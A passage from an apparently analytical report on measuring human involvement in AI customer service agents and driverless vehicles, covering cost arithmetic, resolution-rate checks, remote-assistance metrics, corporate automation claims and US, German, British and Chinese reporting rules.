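Employees write the articles that a customer service AI agent answers from, and must revise them whenever a price, product or policy changes. They also write the agent's procedures, such as Nubank's routines, and set its rules, such as the largest refund it may issue alone and the requests it must hand over. Other employees read finished conversations or, as at Salesforce, test the agent's answers. When they find a mistake, somebody has to correct its source and then help the customers it affected.

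The last of these jobs can take by far the most time. Suppose a company has 20,000 conversations a month, and an outdated article leads to a wrong answer in 2% of them. Correcting the article might take 20 minutes, but contacting the 400 affected customers at 12 minutes each would take 80 hours. The company could save those hours by correcting only the article, and its resolution rate would not change.

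Much of this work does not grow with the number of conversations. An article on refunds takes as long to write for 100 readers as for 100,000. If two people do all the writing, rule-setting and reviewing, each for 160 hours a month at $45 an hour, their pay comes to $14,400 a month. That adds 7 cents to the cost of each conversation at a company with 200,000 conversations a month, 72 cents at one with 20,000, and $7.20 at one with 2,000. The smallest company might do better to have the same two people answer customers directly.

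Reviewing is the exception, because its cost rises with the number of conversations people read. Reviewers in Singh and colleagues' study of voice agents needed roughly half an hour per conversation, which would cost $22.50 at $45 an hour. At that rate, reviewing 1% of conversations would add about 23 cents to the average cost of a conversation, and reviewing 5% would add $1.13, more than the 99 cents Intercom charges for a resolution. An ordinary five-minute check would cost a sixth as much, but the reviewer might not notice that a refund never arrived.

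### What a support case costs

The cost of a conversation with an AI agent has three parts:

cost per conversation = (AI fee × share of conversations billed) + (cost of a case handled by an employee × share that reaches one) + surrounding work per conversation

In the table's example, an employee costs $30 an hour and spends 12 minutes on a case, so each case costs $6. The AI company bills 65% of conversations as resolved, the surrounding work costs 72 cents per conversation, and every customer whose problem the AI agent does not solve eventually reaches an employee. The table uses two of the prices that companies charge per resolution, 99 cents and $2.

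| Share truly solved by AI | Employee follow-up | Total at $0.99 | Saving at $0.99 | Total at $2 | Saving at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $2.10 | $3.46 | $2.54 | $4.12 | $1.88 |
| 50% | $3.00 | $4.36 | $1.64 | $5.02 | $0.98 |
| 30% | $4.20 | $5.56 | $0.44 | $6.22 | −$0.22 |

The reported resolution rate is 65% in every row. At the $2 price, the saving falls by almost half if the AI agent really solves 50% of problems, and turns into a small loss if it solves 30%. The break-even point is:

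(AI fee × share billed + surrounding work) ÷ cost of a case handled by an employee

The break-even point is about 34% at $2 and 23% at 99 cents. The AI agent can fail more often and still break even where cases are expensive for employees to handle. If each case took an employee an hour and cost $30, the break-even point at $2 would be below 7%.

A failed conversation may also give the employee more work. If undoing the AI agent's mistakes and calming the customer added six minutes to every follow-up case, each case would cost $9. At the $2 price and a true success rate of 50%, the total would be $6.52, more than the $6 the company would pay without AI. Details the agent has already collected would offset some of the added cost.

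The service costs less when customers give up. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, the AI agent solved 500 problems, 400 customers reached an employee and 100 gave up. At the $2 price, the company would save $1.58 per conversation, compared with 98 cents if those 100 people had insisted on an answer. Its accounts would show the 60-cent difference as a gain from automation.

The calculation also assumes that an employee would otherwise have handled every conversation. If only 600 of the 1,000 customers would have contacted an employee without the AI agent, the company would have spent $3,600. With the agent, it spends $2,400 on employees, $1,300 on AI fees and $720 on the surrounding work, for a total of $4,420. It pays $820 more, and its employees handle 200 fewer cases. Whether the extra $820 is well spent depends on how much the additional answers are worth to the customers who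 would not otherwise have asked.

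## How should human involvement be measured?

A company can measure how often people act, how long they work, how many rides or conversations involve them, or how many would have failed without them. The choice of measure can change which of two services looks more automated.

### Four measures

The table gives a formula for each measure in both industries.

| Measure | Driverless rides | AI customer service |
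|---|---|---|
| Interventions per unit | (answered requests + remote driving + roadside retrievals) ÷ rides | (hand-offs + approvals + corrections) ÷ conversations |
| Human minutes per unit | paid minutes of remote, roadside and depot staff ÷ rides | paid minutes of support staff, reviewers and writers ÷ solved cases |
| Untouched share | rides during which no employee acted ÷ all rides | conversations in which no employee acted ÷ all conversations |
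| Dependence | rides that would have failed without a person ÷ all rides | conversations that would have failed without a person ÷ all conversations |

Suppose two robotaxi services each provide 1,000 rides. Service A's cars ask for help once on each of 300 rides, and a remote assistant takes 10 seconds to answer. Without help, 30 of those rides would have failed. Service B's cars ask for help twice on each of 50 rides, and each answer takes three minutes. Without help, 45 of those rides would have failed. Remote staff at both companies are busy for half of their paid time.

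| Measure | Service A | Service B | Which looks more automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per ride | 0.3 | 0.1 | B |
| Human minutes per ride | 0.1 | 0.6 | A |
| Untouched share | 70% | 95% | B |
| Dependence | 3% | 4.5% | A |

Service B could truthfully advertise that 95% of its rides involve no human help, even though it pays for six times as much remote labor per ride. Similarly, in customer service, a bank whose employees spend 20 seconds approving every refund may involve staff in more conversations than a shop that hands a few long disputes to employees, yet pay for much less staff time.

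Human minutes are the best guide to costs and jobs. The number of interventions matters more when planning for a surge, because many short requests can arrive at once. The untouched share shows whether help is spread thinly over many customers or concentrated on a few. Dependence comes closest to what most people mean when they ask whether a service runs by itself, but it is the hardest to measure.

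### A robot that covers 99.2% of its distance alone

A measure of human involvement can leave out important details. For example, on December 2, 2026, Woowa Brothers, which runs the food delivery app Baemin, announced that its delivery robots in Seoul had completed 99.2% of their travel distance without human intervention (Lee, 2026, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*). The article's headline refers to journeys, but the company measured distance. The figure is the company's own, and Lee does not define an intervention.

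Four days later, the headline of *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) added that remote staff still steer the robot through every crosswalk. Rojas cites Lee's article for the 99.2%, but that article contains nothing about staff steering at crosswalks. The claim also fits poorly with the number. On a one-kilometer trip, the remaining 0.8% is eight meters, about the width of a two-lane street. Staff could steer a robot across one such street per kilometer, but hardly across every street in a dense part of the city.

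However, staff could help at every crossing without changing the 99.2% figure. If a robot stops at the curb, waits for a person to confirm that it may go, and then drives across by itself, the person's share of the distance is zero, even though a wrong answer could put the robot in front of a car.

Distance also does not show how many trips needed help. If staff steered for 0.8% of the distance over 100 one-kilometer trips, they steered for 800 meters in total. They might have steered for eight meters on every trip, or for 80 meters on each of 10 trips and not at all on the other 90.

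Human involvement is much larger when measured by paid time than by distance. When the service began in February 2025, one operator had to watch two or three robots on a screen continuously. By April 2026 one operator handled more than 10, and by December more than 20, according to 변 (2026), in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*. That is about the size of the whole fleet. The robots run 14 hours a day and drive a little over 7,000 kilometers a month by themselves. If one operator is on duty throughout, the company pays for about 420 hours of supervision a month, or 3.6 minutes per kilometer. A courier walking at 5 kilometers an hour would need 12 minutes per kilometer, so paid supervision would take about 30% of the courier's time, although human involvement is only 0.8% by distance.

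The operator is probably not busy for all of that time and could supervise more robots if the company added them. The ratio of 20 robots per operator also makes the service look more automated than it is, because most of the robots are standing still at any given moment. At walking pace, covering 7,000 kilometers in 420 hours requires only three or four moving robots on average.

Woowa Brothers attributes its gains to a monitoring system that now assigns operators a task only when a robot needs help, so they no longer have to watch every robot. Much of the rise in robots per operator may therefore come from this change in monitoring, and the robots' driving may have improved only slightly in recent months. In August 2026, Kim Byung-oh, head of the company's robotics lab, said in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다* (전, 2026) that the robots already did about 99% of the driving themselves and that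 the company was still trying to reduce the remaining 1%.

Measuring human involvement by distance travelled also leaves out physical work. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a field study of delivery robots at two sites in Seoul, describes an employee who followed two to five robots and monitored them from a distance. People also loaded the food by hand. A robot followed this way could still cover 100% of its route without an intervention.

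### Choosing the denominator

The same change in human involvement can look larger or smaller depending on whether a company measures it per delivery, per kilometer or per hour. Woowa Brothers reports that remote interventions per robot delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the average distance per order rose by 17%, while the time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17%. If these changes cover roughly the same period as the fall in interventions, the robots need about one-ninth as many interventions per kilometer as at the start, but about one-seventh as many per hour.

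Fewer interventions per mile may not mean less work per hour for supervisors if the robots also move faster. Rojas reports that new software from Serve Robotics, an American delivery robot company, cut supervisors' interventions by a third and made the robots more than 50% faster in crowded places. He does not say whether the interventions are per mile, per hour or per delivery. If they are per mile, a robot that needs two-thirds as many but moves 1.5 times as fast needs the same number per hour. In those crowded places, a supervisor would have as much to do for each moving robot as before, although the robots would complete more deliveries.

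Companies that plan staffing need a rate per hour, while a rate per mile is more useful to engineers who want to know how often the software meets something it cannot handle. Passengers and investors may care more about the rate per ride. Waymo's California figures showed that help can stay constant per mile and still rise per ride when cars drive farther without passengers. If a company publishes the number of interventions along with total miles, hours and rides, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

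In customer service, the main choice is whether to measure human involvement per conversation or per solved case. Suppose employees spend 3,000 minutes a month on a service with 1,000 conversations, and the AI agent or a person solves the problems of 800 customers. The company then makes it harder to reach an employee, and staff time falls to 2,400 minutes, but only 600 problems get solved.

| | Before | After |
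|---|---|---|
| Staff minutes per conversation | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Staff minutes per solved case | 3.75 | 4.0 |

Per conversation, the service appears 20% more efficient. Per solved case it has become less efficient, and 200 more customers have gone without help.

The unit should also mean the same thing for both services in a comparison. Baemin's customers have to collect their orders on the ground floor, and Kim says this makes some people hesitate to use the service. A human courier could bring the order to the door. Comparing staff minutes per delivery would count the customer's trip downstairs as a saving in labor.

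### What California's disengagement rate measured

For years, the best-known public statistic on human involvement in self-driving cars was California's disengagement rate. It was the number of times people or the system switched off autonomous mode per mile driven in that mode. The state stopped requiring disengagement reports when it changed its rules on April 28, 2026.

According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement meant switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required it. In a test car, the safety reasons included a test driver needing to take immediate control. Companies had to report their mileage, their disengagements and the reason for each disengagement.

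Companies objected that the reports took a lot of work to compile and included routine events that had nothing to do with safety. The California DMV accepted this and dropped the requirement, which its *Final Statement of Reasons* says "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The document describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary ones, which is broader than the definition in the Assembly's paper. If a test driver took over near a cyclist as a precaution, the DMV's description would count the event but the Assembly's definition might not, so two companies with identical cars could report different rates.

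Critics distrusted the rate for a different reason. A company could easily improve it without improving its software, by testing on wide, quiet streets or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Waiting longer would make the testing more dangerous, even though the published figure would make it look safer.

The disengagement rate was even less useful for measuring remote assistance. When a remote assistant advises a car, the autonomous mode stays on, so there is no disengagement to report. A car could send ten requests for help on one trip and still have no disengagements on its record. If the Waymo that passed the school bus in Austin had been on a test drive in California, the remote assistant's wrong answer would not have counted as a disengagement either.

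Companies also had to report disengagements only for vehicles with a testing permit. They logged about 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. Waymo's commercial service, which carried the public under a deployment permit, covered 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025 without having to report any disengagements.

The new rules replace disengagements with several other measures, including "immobilizations," in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve or drive it. Reports must include how many minutes the car stood there before a person drove it, which would have been useful after the San Francisco power cut. But a stop does not count if the car moves again after a remote assistant's advice. Waymo recorded 1,593 long stops on the day of the power cut, and at most the 63 or so that ended in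 a retrieval would have counted.

### What a low crash rate leaves open

Some companies answer questions about remote staff with safety figures. Senator Markey asked Waymo and Nuro how often their cars call for help, and neither gave a rate. Waymo wrote in its letter to him, which is in Interiano's file, that its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas over their first 127 million driverless miles. Nuro wrote that it had driven 1.7 million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident.

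A crash rate measures how well the software and the people supporting it perform together. A fleet with an attentive safety driver in every car might have an excellent record because the drivers prevented crashes. The rate also doesn't count the time an employee spends, which may be an hour, when a car blocks an intersection and has to be driven away.

Crashes are too rare to reflect changes in the human workload. If a fleet had one injury crash per million miles and its cars sent a request for help every 10 miles, there would be 100,000 requests for each crash. The company could halve or double the number of requests without a noticeable change in its safety record. The crash rate is still essential for judging whether the human help is good enough.

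### Would it help to count only requests that changed the car's plan?

Waymo's objection to publishing its request count was that the software resolves most requests by itself. May Mobility's was that companies count sessions differently.

The senator had already suggested a partial solution. He asked how often cars request help, and also what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. None of the seven companies gave that proportion. Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential, Aurora said only that the frequency varies, and Tesla skipped the question.

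Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 requests, divided as follows. The numbers are invented.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The software resolved the problem before anyone answered | 700 |
| A person checked whether the cabin was clean or empty | 60 |
| A person confirmed something the car was about to do anyway | 110 |
| A person approved a plan that the car would not carry out without approval | 100 |
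| A person changed the plan | 30 |

Counting only changed plans reduces the total from 1,000 to 30. This meets Waymo's objection by excluding the cabin checks and the 700 requests that the software resolved. But it also excludes the 100 cases in which the car would have stayed put until somebody approved its plan. For example, the confirmations that Waymo's cars waited for at dark traffic lights in San Francisco wouldn't count, because they didn't change the cars' plans.

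This also makes the measure easy to manipulate. If a company had its software propose plans for staff to approve, as Motional does, it could turn most of its changed plans into approvals. Its published figure would then fall even if the same number of people did the same amount of work.

A better count would include every request in which the answer changed what the car did. In the example, that is 130 requests. The count would also include wrong answers, such as the one in Austin.

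May Mobility's objection would still partly apply. One company might program its cars to request human approval before crossing a double yellow line, while another leaves the choice to the software, so their counts would differ even on identical roads. Human minutes are easier to compare because a paid minute means much the same at every company, and the total depends less on whether a company calls its employee's action a session, an approval or a suggestion. Each company still has to state which staff it includes, since a remote assistant at one company may also do work that rider support handles at another.

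The companies already collect much of the necessary data. Waymo logs every interaction between a remote assistant and a car, and evaluates its assistants partly by handling time. Motional tracks how long it takes to connect and resolve a request. Aurora records each session from the moment an employee opens the remote assistance software.

### Testing what happens without help

To estimate dependence, a company has to find out what its system does when nobody answers. It can do this for robotaxis in simulation:

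1. Draw a random sample of requests that people answered.
2. Recreate each situation in simulation and remove the answer.
3. Record whether the car continues by itself within a fixed time, stops safely but stays stuck, or does something dangerous.

The company should publish the last two outcomes separately, because people are needed to finish the trip when a car stays stuck, but for safety when it does something dangerous. Some companies already have the basic tools. Waymo trains its remote assistants with playback of real events, and May Mobility builds simulations of real interactions that its staff could have handled better.

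Simulation has a serious weakness in these cases, because a stuck car often gets free when somebody else acts. A delivery driver may return and move the van, or another motorist may wave the car through. The simulation's result therefore depends on assumptions about how those people would have behaved if the car had waited longer.

Real delays can provide better evidence. Sometimes a car waits a minute because all the remote assistants are busy, and its software may resolve the problem in the meantime. By comparing short waits with long ones, a company could estimate how many requests would have resolved themselves. If two companies use the same software, and it resolves 50% of problems within five seconds and 80% within a minute, the company whose staff answer in five seconds will report that 50% of requests resolved themselves, while the one whose staff take a minute will report 80%. Waymo's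 statement that most requests resolve themselves therefore depends partly on how quickly its staff answer.

However, long waits aren't random, because they happen during power cuts and other unusual events, when cars get stuck for unusual reasons. To correct for this, a company could delay randomly chosen answers by 30 seconds, but only when the car is empty and parked out of traffic. The company would learn little about busy intersections, where such an experiment would be irresponsible.

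Claims about safe stopping are easier to test. Motional says its cars come to a controlled stop if they lose their connection while a person is helping them, and Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe when nobody answers. An evaluator could test this on a closed track by ignoring requests for help or cutting the connection. A good result would confirm that the vehicle stops safely, but not that it can finish the trip.

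Tests of individual requests also don't measure a company's dependence on having a remote assistance center. Zoox monitors its remote staff's workload and can make fewer robotaxis available when the staff are overloaded. A staff shortage might then prevent a passenger from getting a ride that would never have needed help.

Customer service companies can test how much an AI agent depends on employees without making customers wait. If employees approve refunds, the company can record what the agent proposed before an employee saw it. Suppose employees approve 980 out of 1,000 refunds unchanged and correct the other 20. Employees intervened 1,000 times, but only 20 refunds would have gone wrong without them. Checking all 1,000 may still be worth the cost if those 20 mistakes were large.

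When an employee takes over a conversation, the AI agent can keep drafting replies without sending them. Reviewers can then compare its proposed solution with what the employee did. This works well when the answer is a specific action, such as replacing a lost card, but less well when the solution depends on how the customer would have responded to the draft.

### How to check "resolved" conversations

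A company that counts a conversation as resolved when the customer stops replying can check its resolution rate by looking for customers who come back. It would take the conversations counted as resolved by its AI agent in one month and search for later contacts from the same people by chat, phone, email or any other channel. To do this, it has to link each customer's phone number, email address and account, then decide whether the new contact is about the same problem. Searching the 30 days after each conversation would catch most cases where a refund never arrived.

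Customers also come back after talking to employees, so the AI agent's result should be compared with the employees' result on similar problems. If 12% of customers return after the AI agent resolves a problem and 9% return after an employee does, the difference is three percentage points.

Counting repeat contacts misses customers who give up, switch to a competitor or dispute a charge with their bank. To find them, the company has to review a random sample of conversations marked as resolved and check the outcome in its own records, for example whether the refund went through. If the records are not enough, it can ask the customer.

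Suppose a company reports that its AI agent resolves 70% of conversations. Reviewers check 400 of the "resolved" ones and find that 60 of the problems were not solved. The error rate is 60 ÷ 400 = 15%. The margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is:

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400) = about 3.5 percentage points

The true error rate is therefore probably between 11.5% and 18.5%. The company corrects the resolution rate by multiplying it by the share of resolutions that were real: 70% × 0.85 = 59.5%. Allowing for the margin of error, the corrected rate is between 57% and 62%.

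A sample of 400 is almost equally precise whether the company has 50,000 resolved conversations or five million. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many reviews. It is often more useful to look separately at customers who confirmed that they were helped and customers who went silent, because errors are likely to be concentrated in the second group.

This check can only lower the resolution rate, since it covers only conversations that the company counted as successes. Reviewers should also sample the other 30% of conversations. If the AI agent had solved the problem in 5% of those, the corrected rate would rise by 1.5 points, to 61%. The larger risk is that reviewers read only the transcript and miss refunds that the payment system rejected, which would make the 15% estimate of wrongly counted successes too low.

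### A minimum set of figures

If a company published only one measure, human minutes per unit would be the best choice, because it is hard to reduce by renaming or reclassifying the work. It might still not reflect long waits, unsolved problems or work done by people the company does not pay, such as firefighters who move a stuck car. A slightly larger set of measures would cover these gaps.

For driverless rides, a company should publish at least these figures every quarter:

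| Figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Driverless miles and completed rides, with empty miles shown separately | How much service the company provides with nobody monitoring from inside the car |
| Paid hours of remote, roadside and depot staff, including contractors | How much labor each ride or mile takes, and which kind |
| Requests that a person answered, and how many of them changed what the car did | How often people act, without the requests that the software resolved |
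| Share of rides with no human action | Whether help is concentrated on a few difficult rides |
| Median time to an answer and the time for the slowest 1% | Whether cars wait in long queues that an average would hide |
| Cars that somebody had to move in person, including police and firefighters | Work that remote staff could not do, and how much of it falls on the public |
| Share of sampled requests in which the car would have stayed stuck or become unsafe without an answer | How much the service depends on its remote staff |

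For AI customer service, the equivalent set would be:

| Figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Customer contacts through all channels | Whether the AI agent reduces the demand for help or only moves it from chat to phone |
| Conversations in which an employee acted, including approvals and silent corrections | Human work that a count of hand-offs would miss |
| Paid staff hours per solved case, including reviewing and writing | How much labor remains after automation |
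| Confirmed and assumed resolutions, shown separately | How much of the resolution rate rests on silence |
| Repeat contact within 30 days, for both the AI agent and employees | How many customers come back with the same problem |
| Error rate in a random sample, with the sample size | How far to correct the published resolution rate |
| Share of approvals in which the employee changed the AI agent's action | Whether approval prevents mistakes or is mostly a formality |

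The last driverless figure would require new tests, but companies should be able to get most of the others from logs, payroll and dispatch records they already keep. Customer service companies would have more new work, mainly linking customers across channels and reviewing the sample. Reviewing 400 conversations would take about 33 hours at five minutes each, or 200 hours at the half hour that careful reviewers needed in the study of voice agents. Two hundred hours is more than a month of work for one person, but small for a company that handles millions of conversations.

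## Who can check the companies' figures?

The companies hold nearly all the records that show how much human help their services use. Regulators see part of what happens on the road, mainly crashes and long stops. For AI customer service, the main checks are business customers who dispute a bill and investigators who act after a false claim has misled somebody.

### Three disputed claims of automation

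Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what US companies tell investors, found that Presto had made misleading statements about the system. Presto had claimed that it eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the vast majority of orders required human help. Presto had also failed to disclose that its early units ran on another company's speech recognition.

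Bloomberg reported in December 2023 that workers in places such as the Philippines helped Presto's system with more than 70% of orders, according to the company's filings. Presto was advertising that the system took more than 95% of orders without help from restaurant staff. Both figures could be correct, because the workers abroad were not restaurant staff. Journalists could compare them because Presto was a listed company and had to file reports. The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law but did not fine it because its finances were weak.

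Nate was an app that promised to complete purchases on any shopping site with one tap. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI made the purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. The Information, a technology news site, had reported in 2022 that people handled 60% to 100% of Nate's transactions during the previous year. US fraud law protects investors in private companies such as Nate as well as in public ones.

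Amazon's Just Walk Out shops use cameras and sensors to identify what customers take, so customers can leave without stopping at a checkout. In April 2024, The Information reported that about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022 had required human review, against a target of 50, and that the work involved more than 1,000 people in India. Amazon called this inaccurate. It said that nobody watched shoppers live, that the staff mainly labeled data to train the software, and that they checked only a "small minority" of visits, when the software could not identify purchases with confidence.

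The two accounts may partly describe different work. Labeling a recording to train the software does not affect the shopper's bill, but deciding whether the shopper took one yogurt or two does. Amazon did not publish the share of bills that people decided, so outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate.

Customers could not have discovered any of this by using the services, because a purchase goes through whether software or a person enters it. Waymo's staffing figure rules out constant remote driving, but Waymo is the only source for that figure.

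### What seven companies told a senator

Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to seven developers on February 3, 2026. Among 14 questions, he asked how often their vehicles use remote assistance, for example per mile or per trip. A letter from one senator has no legal force, so the companies could choose what to answer, and none gave a rate. The table lists the reasons given in their replies, which are in Interiano's file.

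| Company | Reason for not giving a rate |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency varies, and operational details are proprietary |
| May Mobility | Competitors could use the data, and companies' numbers are not comparable |
| Motional | No reason |
| Nuro | Details could create security vulnerabilities, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information |
| Tesla | Skipped the question, but wrote that some answers would reveal trade secrets |
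| Waymo | Competitors would learn about its engineering progress and plans for growth |
| Zoox | No reason |

The companies were much more open about how they choose and supervise remote staff. Waymo, for example, wrote that it randomly tests 45% of its remote assistants for drugs and alcohol every three months. It also said that its assistants in the Philippines need a local driver's license but not an American one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers this a safety risk because traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo had already said that it trains these assistants on US road rules.

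Waymo's letter lists the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, yet it gives both the number of assistants on duty and the size of the fleet. This inconsistency makes it harder to accept that every number Waymo withheld would help its rivals.

Several companies objected more to having their figures published than to having them inspected. Aurora offered a briefing that would protect its proprietary information, and Tesla offered to discuss other ways to address the senator's concerns. Waymo pointed out that a letter to a senator could become public without any legal protection for its contents. Much of this objection would not apply to a regulator that can keep data confidential.

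The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced on March 31 that he had asked NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, to investigate. He also promised a bill that would set standards for remote staff's location, qualifications and connection delays, and require companies to report on their work.

### Should companies have to publish how often people help?

Senator Edward J. Markey argues that companies that make bold claims about autonomy and safety should show how much they depend on people. In a letter published in June about Tesla's safety statistics for its driver-assistance software, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal call the difference between what manufacturers and buyers know "a classic market failure" (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The same reasoning applies to remote assistance, since passengers and city officials cannot tell a service that rarely needs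 help from one that needs it on every trip.

Another, more practical reason to publish the number of requests is that without it, nobody can tell whether remote staff are careless or extremely reliable. Suppose a company reports that its remote staff gave five harmful wrong answers in a year. That is one in 200,000 if they answered a million requests, but one in 20 million if they answered 100 million.

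The companies have reason to worry about competitors seeing detailed data. A list of requests by city, hour and type of problem would show rivals where a company's software performs poorly. An annual total would reveal much less, and Cruise stated a rate in 2023 without describing its technology. Nuro's concern about security is also more reasonable for network designs and operating procedures than for a count of requests.

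A better argument against publication is that it could make the cars less safe. If newspapers ranked companies by how rarely their cars request help, engineers would be under pressure to reduce the requests. Some of the requests they eliminated would be unnecessary, but others would come from cars whose software had misinterpreted the road. A company could improve its ranking by programming its cars to continue without help in uncertain situations.

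This is a good reason not to use the request rate as a safety score or publish it without figures for crashes and traffic violations. But it does not justify withholding the rate from regulators, who can check whether a fall in requests came with more mistakes. The strongest case is therefore for companies to give regulators the detailed logs in confidence and the public a yearly total. The public would still have to trust that regulators had enough staff to study the logs.

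### What US regulators collect

#### California

California has the most detailed rules, which two agencies enforce. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) counts how often robotaxis stop for at least 30 seconds and need outside help. The DMV's new rules, adopted in April 2026, leave the CPUC's requirements unchanged, according to Inside Global Tech (2026).

To test or deploy driverless cars, a company must now give the DMV a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety case has to describe:

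- what triggers a request for remote assistance and how quickly staff respond
- what data the remote assistant receives
- the average and maximum latency, and how the company tested its operations with those delays
- how the company trains its remote staff.

Aurora and Tesla gave the senator no latency figures, but they would have to give them to the California DMV to obtain a driverless permit. The DMV's list of required information does not include the number of requests or remote staff. After comments from interested parties, the DMV also clarified that companies must describe how their evidence supports the safety case, but need not submit all of that evidence.

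The DMV's regular reports add little about remote assistance. Their count of immobilizations leaves out stops that end after remote advice. Companies also report system failures, but only when a test driver takes over, so these failure reports don't include requests for help from driverless cars.

The DMV's investigative powers may be more useful. A driverless car in California might illegally pass a school bus after a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer, as happened in Austin. Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees such a violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can then request more information, which could include the car's question and the assistant's reply. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies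 the rules on remote staff's qualifications and training to commercial services as well as tests. But an investigation usually starts when somebody notices a violation. If a remote assistant's wrong answer has no visible effect, it stays in the company's logs.

Outsiders can easily check one of the California DMV's new rules, which requires companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. A city's 911 center can measure response times from its own phone records, as San Francisco's did after the power cut.

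#### Federal crash reports

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires some manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. If a remote employee played a part in a crash, the report may mention it, as Tesla's did after the crash in Houston. Zoox told the senator that its reports would include any role its remote staff played. Zoox and Waymo say they do not ask NHTSA to keep their crash descriptions confidential.

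The order does not cover the far more numerous cases in which remote staff help and nobody crashes. It also doesn't require companies to report their total mileage, so its crash counts can't be turned into rates without data from elsewhere. Rep. Kevin Mullin's office criticizes NHTSA in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Data Act* for weakening its requirements in 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) seeks approval to reinstate the collection of crash reports, with changes. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, supported mandatory reporting in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

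#### Bills that would change the reports

The U.S. Senate's *AV Safety Data Act* (2026), which Markey introduced in January, would also require companies to report miles and "unplanned stoppage events" each month. These events include times when a car stops in a travel lane and cannot continue without a remote operator's help. The company would report how many seconds passed before it intervened and before the problem ended. NHTSA would have to publish the data and could not weaken the requirements for 10 years.

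After the San Francisco power cut, such reports would have supplied the durations missing from Waymo's reply to the state. The bill also has no 30-second minimum, so it would probably count many short stops that California's utilities commission leaves out. It would still miss requests a car sends while moving. The Austin stop is a borderline case, because the Waymo had halted for the bus and it is arguable whether the car was "unable to proceed" without an answer.

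In June 2026, LegiList's *AV Safety Data Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day Markey introduced it. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

A competing proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act, would set federal rules and limit the powers of states and cities. House members advanced it in February by 12 votes to 11 (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, Brooks (2026) objected that the draft required less crash reporting than NHTSA already did. A federal law that overrode California's rules could end the country's only regular public count of remote assistance.

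The next table compares the existing requirements with Markey's bill.

| Requirement | Does it cover remote assistance? |
|---|---|
| CPUC reports on stoppages | Yes, if the car stands still for at least 30 seconds |
| DMV safety case | Yes, but as a description of the system, without a count of requests |
| DMV reports on immobilizations | No, if remote advice gets the car moving |
| Federal crash reports | Only if a reportable crash occurs |
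| AV Safety Data Act (not law) | Yes, if the car stops in a travel lane and cannot continue without help |

Local rules could produce staffing figures. A revised bill in Washington, D.C., would let the city limit remote operators' hours and set a ratio of operators to vehicles (Rogers, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, 2026). To enforce a ratio, the city would need to know how many operators were on duty and how many cars were running. A California bill would add requirements for remote assistants and for technicians who attend incidents (California Senate Committee on Transportation, *Autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

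The U.S. Department of Transportation promised the first federal safety standards for automated vehicles' competency in September 2026, in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. A standard that tests only the software would miss mistakes like the one in Austin, where a person gave the wrong information.

### Duties for remote staff in Germany, Britain and China

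German law comes closest to requiring the records that are missing in the United States. The country's Road Traffic Act requires every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve maneuvers it proposes. The vehicle's keeper must store the number and times of these approvals, commands sent from outside, and data on connection delays. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand the data to check that the vehicle is operating safely.

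An investigator in Germany could therefore establish how often a person approved a maneuver and whether the connection was slow at the time. The law does not require companies to publish this rate, so the public would learn it only if the authority or the company released it. The required records also show approvals more clearly than other kinds of help. For example, a remote employee who answers a factual question about a school bus has not necessarily approved a maneuver.

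Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed operator responsible for a vehicle that has nobody in charge on board. The operator must detect and respond to problems during a journey. An operator commits a crime by giving the authorities false safety information or withholding information they require. A company that told a British regulator what the seven developers told Senator Markey could therefore face prosecution if the regulator had formally required an answer. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

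China has regulated the number of remote staff directly. In December 2023, its transport ministry issued guidelines that included a rule of one remote operator for every three cars. An inspector can check such a ratio by counting people and cars.

### What TÜV SÜD checked at Waymo

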